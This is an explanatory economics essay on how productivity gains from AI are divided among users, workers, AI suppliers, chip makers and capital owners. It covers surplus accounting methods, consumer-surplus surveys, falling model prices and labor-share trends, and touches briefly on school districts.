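# Who captures the economic gains from AI productivity, and what school districts can do with their share

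## What the surplus is and how its division is counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises productivity when an organization uses it to do the same work with less labor, or more work with the same labor. The monetary value of that gain goes to customers if prices fall, to workers if pay rises, and to shareholders if profits rise. The firm that sells the AI can take a share through what it charges, and governments can take one through taxes. Economists disagree about which group gets most of the gain.

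A school district, the local public body that runs the schools in most of the United States, differs from a company in that it has no shareholders and charges almost nothing for its services. Its money comes from property taxes and from state and federal grants. If AI saves a district some labor, that saving may not turn into money. If it does, the school board has to decide whether taxpayers get the money back or the schools keep it.

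### The terms

Suppose an office charges $200 to prepare a tax return. The work costs the office $170, and the customer would pay up to $260 for it. The *economic surplus* is the value the return creates beyond what it costs to produce, whoever receives it, which here is $90. The customer receives $60 of that as *consumer surplus*, which is the most users would pay for something, or the least they would accept to give it up, minus what they do pay. The office receives the other $30 as *profit*, its revenue minus its costs. If the price were $190, the customer would receive $10 more and the office $10 less, but the surplus would still be $90.

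In economics, *rent* is income above what it takes to keep a worker, firm or asset in its present use. A preparer who earns $40,000 and would quit only if pay dropped below $36,000 receives a rent of $4,000. Profit can include rent too. An owner who makes $30,000 a year from the office, and could make $25,000 with the same money and effort elsewhere, has a rent of $5,000. In theory, a tax or a hard bargain can take up to $5,000 without driving the owner out of business, but if it takes more, the owner would do better to close.

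*Pass-through* is the share of a cost saving or productivity gain that reaches others through prices or wages. If new software cuts an office's cost of preparing a tax return by $20 and the office lowers its price by $5, pass-through to customers is 25 percent.

Consumer surplus is the hardest of these to measure because invoices don't show it. Surplus accounting uses only prices, wages and profits, which are recorded in the books.

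### Surplus accounting

The American economist John Kendrick made an early version of this calculation for the whole private economy in *Productivity, Factor Prices, and Real Incomes* (1961). He compared what labor earned with what it would have earned if real hourly pay had not changed, and did the same for capital using its real rate of return. Between 1919 and 1957, productivity growth added about $94 billion a year to American income, in 1929 dollars, and labor received 99 percent of it. Real hourly pay rose by 179 percent, while the real return on a unit of capital rose by 11 percent. Labor's share of the gain varied over shorter periods, from 69 percent in 1937 to 1948 to 135 percent in 1929 to 1937, when the real return on a unit of capital fell.

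Customers do not appear in this calculation because Kendrick divided all incomes by the prices of the things people buy, so a price cut counts as a rise in real pay and real profit. This is reasonable for a whole economy, where the customers are largely the same people as the workers and owners, but it is no use for a single firm.

A French state research center, the Centre d'Étude des Revenus et des Coûts (CERC), developed the version that a single firm can use. Levant and Nikitin's *History of an unsuccessful performance measurement innovation* dates the work from 1966 and traces it to a request from the French government. The first users were the national railway, gas, electricity and coal companies, according to *Who profits from productivity gains?*, an interview with two economists who have revived the method, published by the French business school IÉSEG. The method then fell out of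 use. The interview gives technical reasons, mainly the detailed records the method needs, and adds that the results are sensitive because a sheet showing who received the gains is uncomfortable to bring to a wage negotiation.

The method starts from the fact that a firm's revenue in any year equals everything it pays out, provided that profit counts as a payment to the owner. The change in revenue from one year to the next therefore equals the change in payments. Each change has two parts, one due to quantities and one due to prices. Put the quantities on one side and the prices on the other, and the result is

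Σ p·Δy − Σ w·Δx = −Σ y′·Δp + Σ x′·Δw

Here p and w are the first year's prices of outputs and inputs, Δy and Δx are the changes in their quantities, Δp and Δw are the changes in their prices, and y′ and x′ are the second year's quantities. Σ means the sum over all outputs or inputs. The left side is the *productivity surplus*, the value of the extra output minus the value of the extra inputs, both at the first year's prices. The right side is the sum of the price advantages. A customer's advantage is a lower price, hence the minus sign. A worker's is higher pay, a supplier's is a higher charge, and the owner's is a higher profit. The two sides are equal, so the firm can distribute exactly what it has gained in productivity, and if one party receives more than that, another has to give something up.

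Suppose four preparers at the tax office do 1,000 returns in the first year. In the second year, with better software, three preparers do the same number.

| | First year | Second year | Price advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from 1,000 returns | $200,000 (at $200) | $185,000 (at $185) | Customers: $15,000 |
| Preparers | $160,000 (4 at $40,000) | $129,000 (3 at $43,000) | Workers: $9,000 |
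| Software | $10,000 | $16,000 | Supplier: $6,000 |
| Profit | $30,000 | $40,000 | Owner: $10,000 |

The office produces the same output with one fewer preparer, so the productivity surplus is one salary at the old rate, $40,000. The four advantages add up to the same amount. Customers received $15,000 of it, a pass-through of 37.5 percent, and the software firm received 15 percent.

One of two choices that affect the figures is which year's prices and quantities to use. With the second year's prices on the left and the first year's quantities on the right, the surplus is $43,000, and the workers' part is $12,000 because the $3,000 raise now applies to four preparers. Economists usually average the two versions, which gives a surplus of $41,500 here.

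The other choice is how to treat inflation. *L'impact de l'inflation sur la distribution des gains de productivité de l'agriculture* (Boussemart, Kahindo and Parvulescu, 2025) proves that correcting every price for general inflation shifts the division toward customers without changing the total. Suppose prices in general rose 3 percent between the office's two years. In first-year dollars, customers then gain about $20,400, workers about $5,200, the supplier $5,500 and the owner $8,800. The total is still $40,000. The division changes because a price that stays the same while others rise has fallen in real terms, and part of the workers' raise only kept up with the cost of living.

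In these accounts, "customers" means whoever buys next, so gains credited to customers may not reach shoppers. The same French study found that real farm prices in France fell by 62 percent between 1959 and 2009, while shoppers paid only 22 percent less for farm products and 14 percent less for processed food. Some of that gap is the cost of processing and transport, which farmers' productivity could not lower, but the study concludes that food companies and retailers kept a significant part of the farmers' price cuts.

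### The worker who left

The tax office's account leaves out the fourth preparer, who earned $40,000 in the first year and nothing from the office in the second. The office's payroll fell by $31,000, but the workers' line shows a gain of $9,000 because only people who are still being paid can receive a price advantage.

How much the fourth preparer loses depends on whether they find another job, how soon, and at what pay. If they find a similar job at $38,000 after a month's search, they lose about a month's pay and then $2,000 a year. If they never work again, they lose the whole $40,000 a year, less whatever the free time is worth to them.

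Whether the preparer finds other work affects whether the surplus is real. The identity values the freed year of labor at its old price, which is right if another employer uses that labor at about that value. The country then has the same 1,000 tax returns plus whatever the preparer produces in the new job. If the preparer stays idle, the country has only the same 1,000 returns, and the $40,000 shared among customers, colleagues, supplier and owner is the $40,000 that the preparer used to earn.

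Economists often use the Kaldor-Hicks criterion to set such losses aside. *Demand and supply refresher*, a chapter in a university textbook, states that under this criterion a change is socially desirable if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. The tax office example meets the criterion whenever the preparer loses less than $40,000, even though nobody compensates the preparer, because the criterion requires only that the winners could do so.

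### Sixty-three American industries

*Generation and distribution of the total factor productivity gains in US industries*, by Jean-Philippe Boussemart, Hervé Leleu and Edward Mensah (*Applied Economics*, 2016), applied the method to 63 industries from 1987 to 2012. It used the production accounts of the federal Bureau of Economic Analysis. For each industry, it split every change in value into a quantity part and a price part, as in the tax office case, and corrected the prices for general inflation. Total factor productivity rose by about 0.8 percent a year, meaning that output grew that much faster than all inputs combined. Employees received 49 percent of the accumulated surplus, firms 39 percent in profits, and suppliers of materials and services 12.1 percent. Customers and the providers of equipment and buildings both lost on balance.

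*Generation and Distribution of Total Factor Productivity Gains in US Industries* (Boussemart, Leleu and Mensah, 2014), the working paper behind the article, stops a year earlier and gives slightly different shares of 50.7, 37.8 and 11.5 percent. These are shares of a total that averaged $180.6 billion a year in 2005 dollars. Productivity supplied only 76.2 percent of that total, while customers supplied 16.6 percent by paying higher real prices and the equipment and building side supplied 7.2 percent. The employees' part is closer to two-thirds when measured against the productivity surplus alone.

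The figures show customers losing over a quarter of a century in which computers became enormously cheaper, probably largely because the figures are corrected for inflation. The general price index is an average of what the economy's industries charge, so the prices of all industries together cannot fall far relative to it. This leaves the customers' share for the whole economy little room to move, and consumers' gains from productivity appear instead as higher real wages and profits, much as they did in Kendrick's figures. The overall shares are therefore weak evidence that consumers missed out.

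Comparing industries with one another avoids this problem, and customers do well in that comparison. The working paper splits the industries into halves with faster and slower productivity growth. Customers gained 0.37 percent of the value of output a year in the faster half and lost 0.85 percent in the slower half. Profits gained 0.59 percent in the faster half and 0.26 percent in the slower. Employees gained nearly the same in both, 0.49 and 0.50 percent, so an industry's pay did not follow its own productivity. A regression on the yearly figures gives a similar result. Of each extra dollar of productivity gain, about 51 cents went to customers, 47 cents to profits and 5 cents to employees. Yearly figures may overstate the share going to profits somewhat, since competitors need time to force a price down.

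Individual industries differed greatly from these averages. According to the IÉSEG working paper, car buyers received 94 percent of their industry's surplus and car workers 4 percent. Bank customers were net contributors, supplying 46 percent of their industry's surplus through higher prices, while 62 percent went to bank profits.

The headline shares for employees and firms have two weaknesses. "Employees" covers everyone on a payroll, including executives, and Boussemart and colleagues conclude that top earners took most of the employees' gain in the later years. They point out that the average real wage grew by 1.45 percent a year from 1987 to 2012, while the median household's real income grew by only 0.65 percent. The profit measure is also broad, covering the surplus of all businesses. It grew by 2.9 percent a year, while corporate profits grew by 6.1 percent. An account limited to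 corporations might well have shown a larger share for owners.

### Accounts for a public body

CERC's first users were state-owned, but the ordinary account fitted them because they sold train tickets, gas, power and coal. A service funded mainly by public money needs a different account. Desmaris (2010), in *La régionalisation ferroviaire en France*, drew one up for regional trains in seven French regions from 2002 to 2005. Fares covered only part of the cost and regional governments paid most of the rest, so Desmaris treated the subsidy per train-kilometer as a price that the public authorities pay. The parties to the account were the passengers, the authorities, the train operator and the separate public company that owned the track.

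Productivity gains over the three years came to €17.2 million, measured using the operator's agreed charges because its true costs were confidential. Passengers gained €14.4 million through lower average fares. The track company, a supplier the service could not do without, nearly doubled its charges in 2004 and gained €110.6 million, more than six times the productivity gains. Taxpayers covered this, and the public authorities ended up €110.9 million worse off.

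A school district is even less like the tax office, because it has no profit line and its main service has no price. That leaves four possible recipients: taxpayers, service users, staff and suppliers. Taxpayers gain if the district lowers its levy, the total property tax it raises in a year. Staff gain through higher pay or a lighter workload, though payroll figures won't show the lighter workload. An AI supplier gains by charging more, as the software firm did in the example. Schooling is already free to pupils and their parents, so their gain has to come as more or better teaching. That gain belongs on the quantity side of the identity, where it has to be multiplied by a price, and public schooling has none. Whoever draws up the account must either value the extra teaching at what it costs to provide or report it in hours and test scores, alongside the other recipients' gains in dollars.

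## The case that users capture most of the gain

Economists who expect customers to receive most of the gain from AI usually argue from competition. At first, an innovator can make something more cheaply than anyone else, so it can charge nearly the old price and keep most of the saving. Rivals then copy the invention or find another way to match it, and they undercut each other to win customers. The price falls toward the cost of production, including a normal return for the owners. The saving lasts as long as people use the invention, but the innovator's share shrinks as rivals catch up.

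Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued that users capture most of the gain from AI in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*. They estimated that Americans received $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year.

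### What innovators kept in the past

The main historical evidence comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Schumpeterian profits are what a firm earns from innovation above the normal return to investment and risk, so they are a kind of rent. Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the surplus from innovation in American business outside farming after the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Later authors round the figure differently, some to 3 percent. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, restates it as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit.

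Nordhaus inferred this share from productivity growth, which shows how much innovation lowered costs, and from profits, which show how much of the savings businesses kept. The two main unknowns in his model are the share of a new saving that the innovator keeps in the first year, which he put at 7 percent, and the rate at which that share fades, which he put at 20 percent a year.

Suppose an invention saves $100 a year from now on. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about 75 cents in the eleventh. The innovator's total never exceeds $35, no matter how long the invention is used. Everyone else gets $93 in the first year, rising toward $100 a year. If future years are discounted at about 9 percent, the innovator gets 2.2 percent of the total savings.

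The result depends on both numbers. If the advantage faded by only 5 percent a year, the innovator's share would be about 4.5 percent. The first-year figure matters more, and other evidence suggests it is higher. Boussemart and colleagues found that 47 cents of each extra dollar of productivity gain went to profits in the same year. Some of that gap comes from booms, when sales, measured productivity and profits all rise together whether or not anyone has innovated. But even if innovators kept 47 percent at first, they would keep only about 15 percent in the long run if their advantage faded by 20 percent a year, so users would still get most of the gain.

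Industries also differ widely from the average. Nobody owns the knowledge behind better weather forecasts, so forecasters pass on nearly all of the benefit, while a drug company with a strong patent can keep much of its drug's value. How well Nordhaus's figure applies to AI depends mainly on whether AI is more like forecasting or drugs.

Nordhaus applied his estimates of the share of surplus that innovators keep to an earlier technology boom. They justified a gain of only $400 billion in the value of internet and computer firms. He calculated that the firms would have gained about $6 trillion, close to what their shares did gain between 1995 and 2000, if they could keep 90 percent of the surplus they created. Nordhaus (2005) extended the work to individual industries in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* and reached the same conclusion. The title refers to an alchemist who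 plans to get rich by making gold but forgets that gold will be cheap once anyone can make it.

Nordhaus concluded that consumers received most of the benefit, while Kendrick found that labor did. The two results are compatible because Kendrick counted price cuts as higher real pay.

### What AI is worth to the people who use it

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) measured consumer surplus directly by asking people how much money they would accept to go without AI. The survey covered American adults who use AI, 1,491 in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person answered one question, which was whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum that a computer picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

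Together, the yes-or-no answers show what share of users would keep AI at each sum offered. The researchers fitted a curve to those shares. The median valuation is the sum at which half of users would give up AI, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500. Someone who gives up AI also stops paying for it, so these valuations are already net of any subscription fee.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
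|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the mean times the number of users times 12. For March 2026, $124.50 × 115 million × 12 is about $172 billion. The number of users comes from a separate survey, which found that 48 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI at the earlier date and 56 percent at the later one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the estimate, raised the total to $183 billion in July 2026. The average valuation fell slightly after March, so all of the growth came from new users.

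Most of this value belongs to a minority of users. The typical user would give up AI for a month for the price of a lunch, and if every user valued it at the median, the March total would be about $16 billion. A curve of the study's type with that mean and median implies that about three users in ten would refuse $100, and that they account for roughly nine-tenths of the $172 billion. Close to half of the mean comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500, where the researchers tested only the two end points, so the total is sensitive to how a few hundred people answered the largest offers. It may well be too low, since 12 percent refused even $500 and the calculation counts nothing above that.

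Another difficulty is that people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Their budget limits what they can pay, but not what they can demand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend their choice because users already have AI, so its value to them is what they would lose. That is the standard view in welfare economics, but it means that suppliers could not charge $124.50. The offers were also hypothetical. Nobody received any money or went a month without AI, and the study lists a test with real stakes as future work.

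Some of the measured value also comes from work. Nearly half of the respondents use AI in their jobs, and they value it more than otherwise similar people who don't. If an employee finishes a report an hour early and goes home, the survey counts the free hour as a consumer's gain. But if the employer fills that hour with another report, the employer gets the benefit instead.

The weakest step is the comparison with suppliers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total with $14.2 billion in worldwide generative AI revenue, the research firm Gartner's mid-2025 forecast for that year. Anthropic alone reported more revenue than that for the third quarter of 2026. Updating the number would not fix the comparison, because much of the newer revenue comes from businesses, whose gains the survey leaves out. Revenue also shouldn't be compared with surplus, because AI companies have very large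 costs to pay from their revenue. The survey is good evidence that some households gain a great deal from AI, but it can't be used to determine how the whole gain is divided between users and suppliers.

### Why AI has become cheaper

The survey suggests why suppliers leave so much value with users. Respondents use 2.6 AI products on average, and the study found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The question was about losing every AI tool at once. Losing just one matters much less to a user because the others do nearly the same job, and a supplier that raises its price can only threaten users with the loss of its own product.

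Business customers can switch even more easily. They pay by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word, and changing supplier can be as simple as changing a setting. In *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the spending-management company Ramp, says that when a new model comes out, billions of dollars of business spending can move between suppliers within a month.

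Much of the pressure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, they trail the best closed models, which are available only through their makers, by six or seven months in cybersecurity skills. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78 percent of tokens in late November 2026, up from 31 percent a year earlier, on OpenRouter's marketplace, where developers buy access to many models. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, which implies that buyers pay about ten times as much per token for them. So AI innovators keep an advantage for a while, as in Nordhaus's model, and they renew it by releasing better models every few months.

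Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, describes how the two companies responded to each other during the summer and fall. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80 percent. On September 22, it released a new version of its mid-priced model, Sol, at half the old price. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day, and Woolf estimates that it costs 40 to 60 percent less to use than the previous version.

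OpenAI attributed its 80 percent cut to Luna's price to efficiency, and its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes the cut as passing savings on to customers. The savings it announced are too small to explain the cut. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on the company's forum, lists serving costs 20 percent lower and token generation at least 15 percent more efficient, which together would lower costs by around 30 percent. The rest of the cut must have come from unlisted savings or from OpenAI's margin. Woolf points out that on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost, Luna at its old price would have lost to an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

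List prices are an imperfect guide, since models improve and some use far more tokens than others for the same job. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) priced whole tasks instead. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on standard science, mathematics and programming tests by the lowest available price, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, it fell by a factor of five to ten a year. At the low end of that range, a job that cost $1,000 would cost $200 a year later and $40 a year after that.

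The researchers then tried to separate the causes of the fall in prices. Anyone with the chips can run an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to cost. The fall in open-weight prices, adjusted for cheaper hardware, suggested that better algorithms alone cut costs about threefold a year. Closed-model prices fell slightly faster than open-weight prices, and the researchers attributed the difference to shrinking margins. Competition therefore appears to have directly caused only a small part of the fall. Its larger effect was to make suppliers pass on savings they might otherwise have kept.

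More recent estimates fall within that range or exceed it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year, but warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in real work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI says that a task costing $1 on the leading models of mid-2025 costs about 6 cents on Luna. That would be a seventeenfold fall in a year, though it is the seller's own comparison.

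The average price per token on OpenRouter also fell, by 84 percent between early January and late November 2026. Part of that drop came from customers moving to cheaper models, and part from AI agents, which reread their earlier work many times at a discount, so it doesn't measure how much the price of the same service fell. Over the same months, the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold, and suppliers as a group collected 8.4 times as much money despite the lower average price.

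The gain goes mainly to users who are content with last year's quality. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest, most capable models on the same tests rose three- to 18-fold a year, because those models are larger and work through problems at greater length. A firm that always needs the best model can therefore pay more each year, even as the price of any fixed level of ability falls sharply.

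### Whether the low prices can last

Users may be getting some of this benefit at investors' expense. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reported in November that token prices had fallen sharply during the year while the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run AI, had risen. He concluded that the industry charges less than it spends and that the gap is growing, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic are fighting for market share. If the tax office's software cost its maker $20,000 to supply and the maker charged $16,000, the office's books would look the same, but $4,000 of the gain would come from the maker's loss and would disappear once the maker had to cover its costs.

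Even if AI prices are subsidized today, the cost of a fixed level of ability is falling so quickly that the subsidy soon becomes unnecessary. If a price covers only half of today's cost, a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms closes the gap in about eight months, provided that chip rents stay the same. Chips are also improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that their performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. Rising rents offset some of this, but they would have to roughly triple every year to cancel the improvement in algorithms.

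The other reply is that many sellers of open-weight models have little reason to subsidize anyone, because a company that rents chips to run somebody else's free model has to cover its costs or close. OpenRouter lists 131 companies that run models for customers, and several often compete to serve the same model. As long as such companies exist, the supplier of a closed model can't charge much more than the cost of the chips for anything an open-weight model does equally well.

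That protection depends on someone continuing to train good models and give them away. China's six leading AI firms, several of which release open-weight models, earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Their rivalry has held down prices without earning them much, and it is unclear how long they will keep paying for expensive training. Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* summarizes an essay in which competition economists Susan Athey of Stanford and Fiona Scott Morton of Yale argue that benefits to consumers are far from inevitable if AI concentrates economic power. For now, the evidence suggests that users capture most of the gain, because falling costs account for most of the drop in prices and enough rivals remain to pass the savings on.

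### When the user is a firm

A household that uses a chatbot gains the difference between what the chatbot is worth to it and what it pays. When a firm uses AI to produce something else, competition among AI suppliers means the gain goes first to the firm. The firm's customers don't share in it until competition from other firms forces the firm to pass it on.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of preparing a tax return by $20. If a town has a dozen tax offices that can all buy the same software, any office that keeps its old price will lose customers to those that lower theirs, so the price will fall by close to $20. If the town has only one office, the owner will choose the most profitable price. In the simplest textbook case, where the number of customers falls steadily as the price rises, that owner passes on half of the saving, or $10. If the AI instead saves money on something that doesn't vary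 with the number of returns, such as the office's own bookkeeping, the most profitable price doesn't change and customers get none of the saving.

The first office in town to adopt the software can keep nearly the whole $20 until the others adopt it too. This is Nordhaus's fading advantage applied to the software's buyer. Cheap AI that anyone can buy should shorten this period, but it won't create competition where barriers such as licenses, strong brands or the trouble of changing banks prevent it. In the industry accounts of Boussemart and colleagues, car buyers did far better than bank customers.

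## The case that owners of AI and other capital capture most of it

Competition passes the gain from AI on to customers only where suppliers face enough of it. Some economists make the market-power argument that the AI industry has too few suppliers, which lets them charge well above cost and keep the difference. The substitution argument is that if machines do most of the work, most income goes to whoever owns the machines, even if every market is competitive.

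The two arguments need different evidence. Market power produces profits above the normal return on investment, but substitution can raise the owners' share of national income even if each dollar of capital earns only the normal return.

### Few suppliers

Training an AI model costs the same however many people use it, which limits how many companies can survive. If a company spends $1 billion a year on training and 1 cent on computing for each task, it has to charge 2 cents a task to break even on 100 billion tasks a year. If a rival with an equally good model takes half the market, both companies have to charge 3 cents, because each spreads its training bill over half as many tasks. A lone supplier can therefore charge almost 3 cents without attracting a rival and collect a rent of nearly $1 billion a year. But a price above running cost doesn't prove that a company is collecting rent,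 since at 2 cents this one charges twice what a task costs to run and only breaks even.

Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, adds that companies that already rent out computing through their own cloud platforms have several advantages. They can reserve scarce chips for themselves, spread training costs over many products, give credits to developers who might otherwise go elsewhere, and build their models into software that customers already use. European competition authorities have named switching costs and access to computing, data and distribution as possible ways to lock customers in or shut rivals out. Marciniak accepts that open-weight models and rented computing make it easier to enter the market, but says new entrants still depend on advanced chips, large clouds and a lot of money. If that is right,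 the lasting rents are more likely to be in chips and data centers than in models.

### Which owners are gaining

Chip makers have the clearest gains so far. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives its gross margin as 74.8 percent, so the goods it sold cost it about a quarter of what customers paid for them. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar of revenue.

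The cost of designing the chips can't explain a profit that large. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter and operating expenses of about $11 billion, including research. Some of the profit is a reward for risks the company took years ago, but most of it looks like rent.

The companies that develop the models are in a much weaker position. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Anthropic's shareholders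 may still do very well if revenue keeps growing, but for now the company pays out everything it collects, much of it to the owners of chips and data centers.

Those data-center owners have some pricing power at the moment, since chip rents rose during 2026, but they also have to buy the chips. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and they have to earn that money back before newer chips make the old ones obsolete. It is hard to tell from cloud companies' published profits whether they will, because those figures combine AI with ordinary storage and hosting.

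The evidence of gains is weakest for the firms that adopt AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The effect could still have grown at companies that already had one. The share could also have stayed flat because competition quickly forced companies to pass the savings on to customers, or because there were few savings to begin with. The survey gives little support to the idea that adopters in general are keeping a large gain.

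Chip profits aren't necessarily a share of AI's productivity gain either. When a company buys chips with investors' money in the hope of future revenue, the chip maker's profit comes from those investors. That profit becomes a share of the gain only if the company's customers eventually pay enough to cover the cost of the chips.

### When machines replace labor

The substitution argument is about 200 years old. Krugman traces it to the British economist David Ricardo, who wrote in 1821 that he had changed his mind and now thought machinery was often "very injurious" to workers. Economists today would call this capital-biased technological change, which raises demand for capital and lowers demand for labor.

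AI can raise the share of income that goes to capital owners even when nobody has market power. Suppose a country's output requires ten equally important tasks, of which machines do four and people do six. If every task costs the same and all markets are competitive, the machines' owners receive 40 percent of income and workers receive 60 percent. If AI then lets machines do two more tasks at the same cost, the owners' share rises to 60 percent.

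Whether the owners' share of income rises as the machines get cheaper depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labor. This is the percentage increase in the capital firms use per worker when the price of labor rises by 1 percent relative to the price of capital. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives the example of wages rising 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2, and the owners' share rises because the extra equipment outweighs its lower relative price. If firms use only 5 percent more, the elasticity is about 0.5 and the owners' share falls. At an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel out and the share stays the same.

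For the ten-task country, the owners' share is

n·r^(1−σ) / (n·r^(1−σ) + 10 − n)

where n is the number of tasks that machines do, r is the cost of a machine's task divided by the cost of a worker's, and σ is the elasticity. With six tasks automated, the owners' shares are:

| Cost of a machine's task | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a worker's | 60% | 60% | 60% |
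| Half | 51% | 60% | 75% |
| One-tenth | 32% | 60% | 94% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold fall in cost leaves the owners with less than the 40 percent share they had before AI. The six automated tasks become so cheap that most spending goes to the four that still need people. This is a version of the Baumol effect, in which labor-intensive services become relatively more expensive as productivity rises elsewhere. At an elasticity of 2, the same fall in cost leaves workers with almost nothing. Whether the rapid fall in AI prices raises or lowers workers' share therefore depends on the elasticity.

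The table assumes that four tasks always need people. If machines could do all ten, people could still find work, but their wage could be no higher than the cost of the machine that would replace them. Their share would shrink toward zero as the number of machines grew.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI and robotics will lead to owners of capital capturing most of the economic gains. They agree with most economists that this hasn't happened before, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the United States has not been a close substitute for labor. In the past, extra machines were worth less when there weren't enough people to operate them, so accumulating capital raised wages and lowered the return on the machines. Trammell and Patel think full automation would end this pattern, but they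 make no claim about when it will arrive.

They also draw on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2021 that worker-replacing technology would hurt poor countries in particular. These countries have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their plentiful labor more productive. If imported machines replace that labor instead, having plentiful labor is no longer an advantage, and each country's income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

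Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the owners' share, but not that it will reach 100 percent. That would require either that machines become perfect substitutes for people in every task or that capital keeps growing faster than labor without limit. For unlimited growth, the return on new capital must always stay above what investors demand, however much capital already exists, and a shortage of land or energy could prevent that.

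Rapid progress also raises the amount a machine must earn to be worth buying. Suppose a $100,000 server loses 30 percent of its value in a year because better ones come out. An investor who wants a 5 percent return needs the server to earn $35,000 that year, compared with $15,000 if it lost only 10 percent. So the progress that makes machines better at replacing people also makes it harder to keep adding more of them at a profit.

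This is a good objection to the claim that workers' share will vanish, but owners could still get most of the gain. Albrecht allows that capital's share might rise to 60 or 70 percent and stay there. Suppose national income doubles from $100 to $200 while the owners' share rises from 40 to 60 percent. The owners' income grows from $40 to $120 and the workers' from $60 to $80, so the owners receive four-fifths of the growth. Workers still earn more than before, even though their share has fallen from 60 to 40 percent.

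Gains to owners of capital would go to fairly few people. Trammell and Patel measure this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock.

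### What has happened to the labor share

The *labor share* is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The best-known US measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), was 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a similar low in the Commerce Department's figures for the whole economy, which put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

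These figures divide up gross income, which includes money that neither workers nor owners keep. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, Richard DiSalvo and Erica York of the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, break down gross income for the second quarter of 2026. Nearly 17 cents of each dollar went to replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and almost 10 cents went to taxes on production, imports and corporate profits. Workers received 68.3 percent of what remained.

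| Measure | Earlier | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share, businesses outside farming | about 63% in the late 20th century | 52.7% |
| Pay and benefits, share of gross income | 58% in 1980 | 49.6% |
| Pay and benefits, share of net income | about 69% in the late 1940s, 75% in the 1970s | 68.3% |
| Profits, interest and rent, share of net income | 17% in 2000 | 22.6% |

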